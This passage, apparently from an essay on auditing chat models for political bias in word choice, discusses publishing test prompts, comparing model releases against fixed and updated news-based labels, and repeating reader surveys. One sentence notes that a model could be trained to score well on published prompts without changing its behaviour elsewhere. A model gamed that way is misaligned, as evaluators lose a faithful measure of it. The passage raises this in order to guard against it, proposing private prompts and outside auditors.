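Developers have reasons to hesitate. Campaigners could lobby over individual labels, and a published list would make the company responsible for words it could otherwise attribute to the training data. A developer could also train a model to do well on the published prompts without changing its wording elsewhere. Keeping some prompts private, or having an outside auditor write new ones, would make this harder. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions for its own test of political bias, so disclosure this detailed is possible.

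At each release, the audit needs two comparisons. One uses the same labels, prompts and news counts as before, to show whether the model has changed. The other uses updated labels and counts, to show whether the model has kept up with usage. If the chat model in the worked example kept the same shares while "unauthorized" became common in the news, the first comparison would show no change and the second would show a smaller distance. The second comparison alone would wrongly suggest that the developer had updated the model's vocabulary.

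The survey of readers also needs repeating, though perhaps less often, because readers from one party can stop accepting a label while its share in the news and in the model's replies stays the same.
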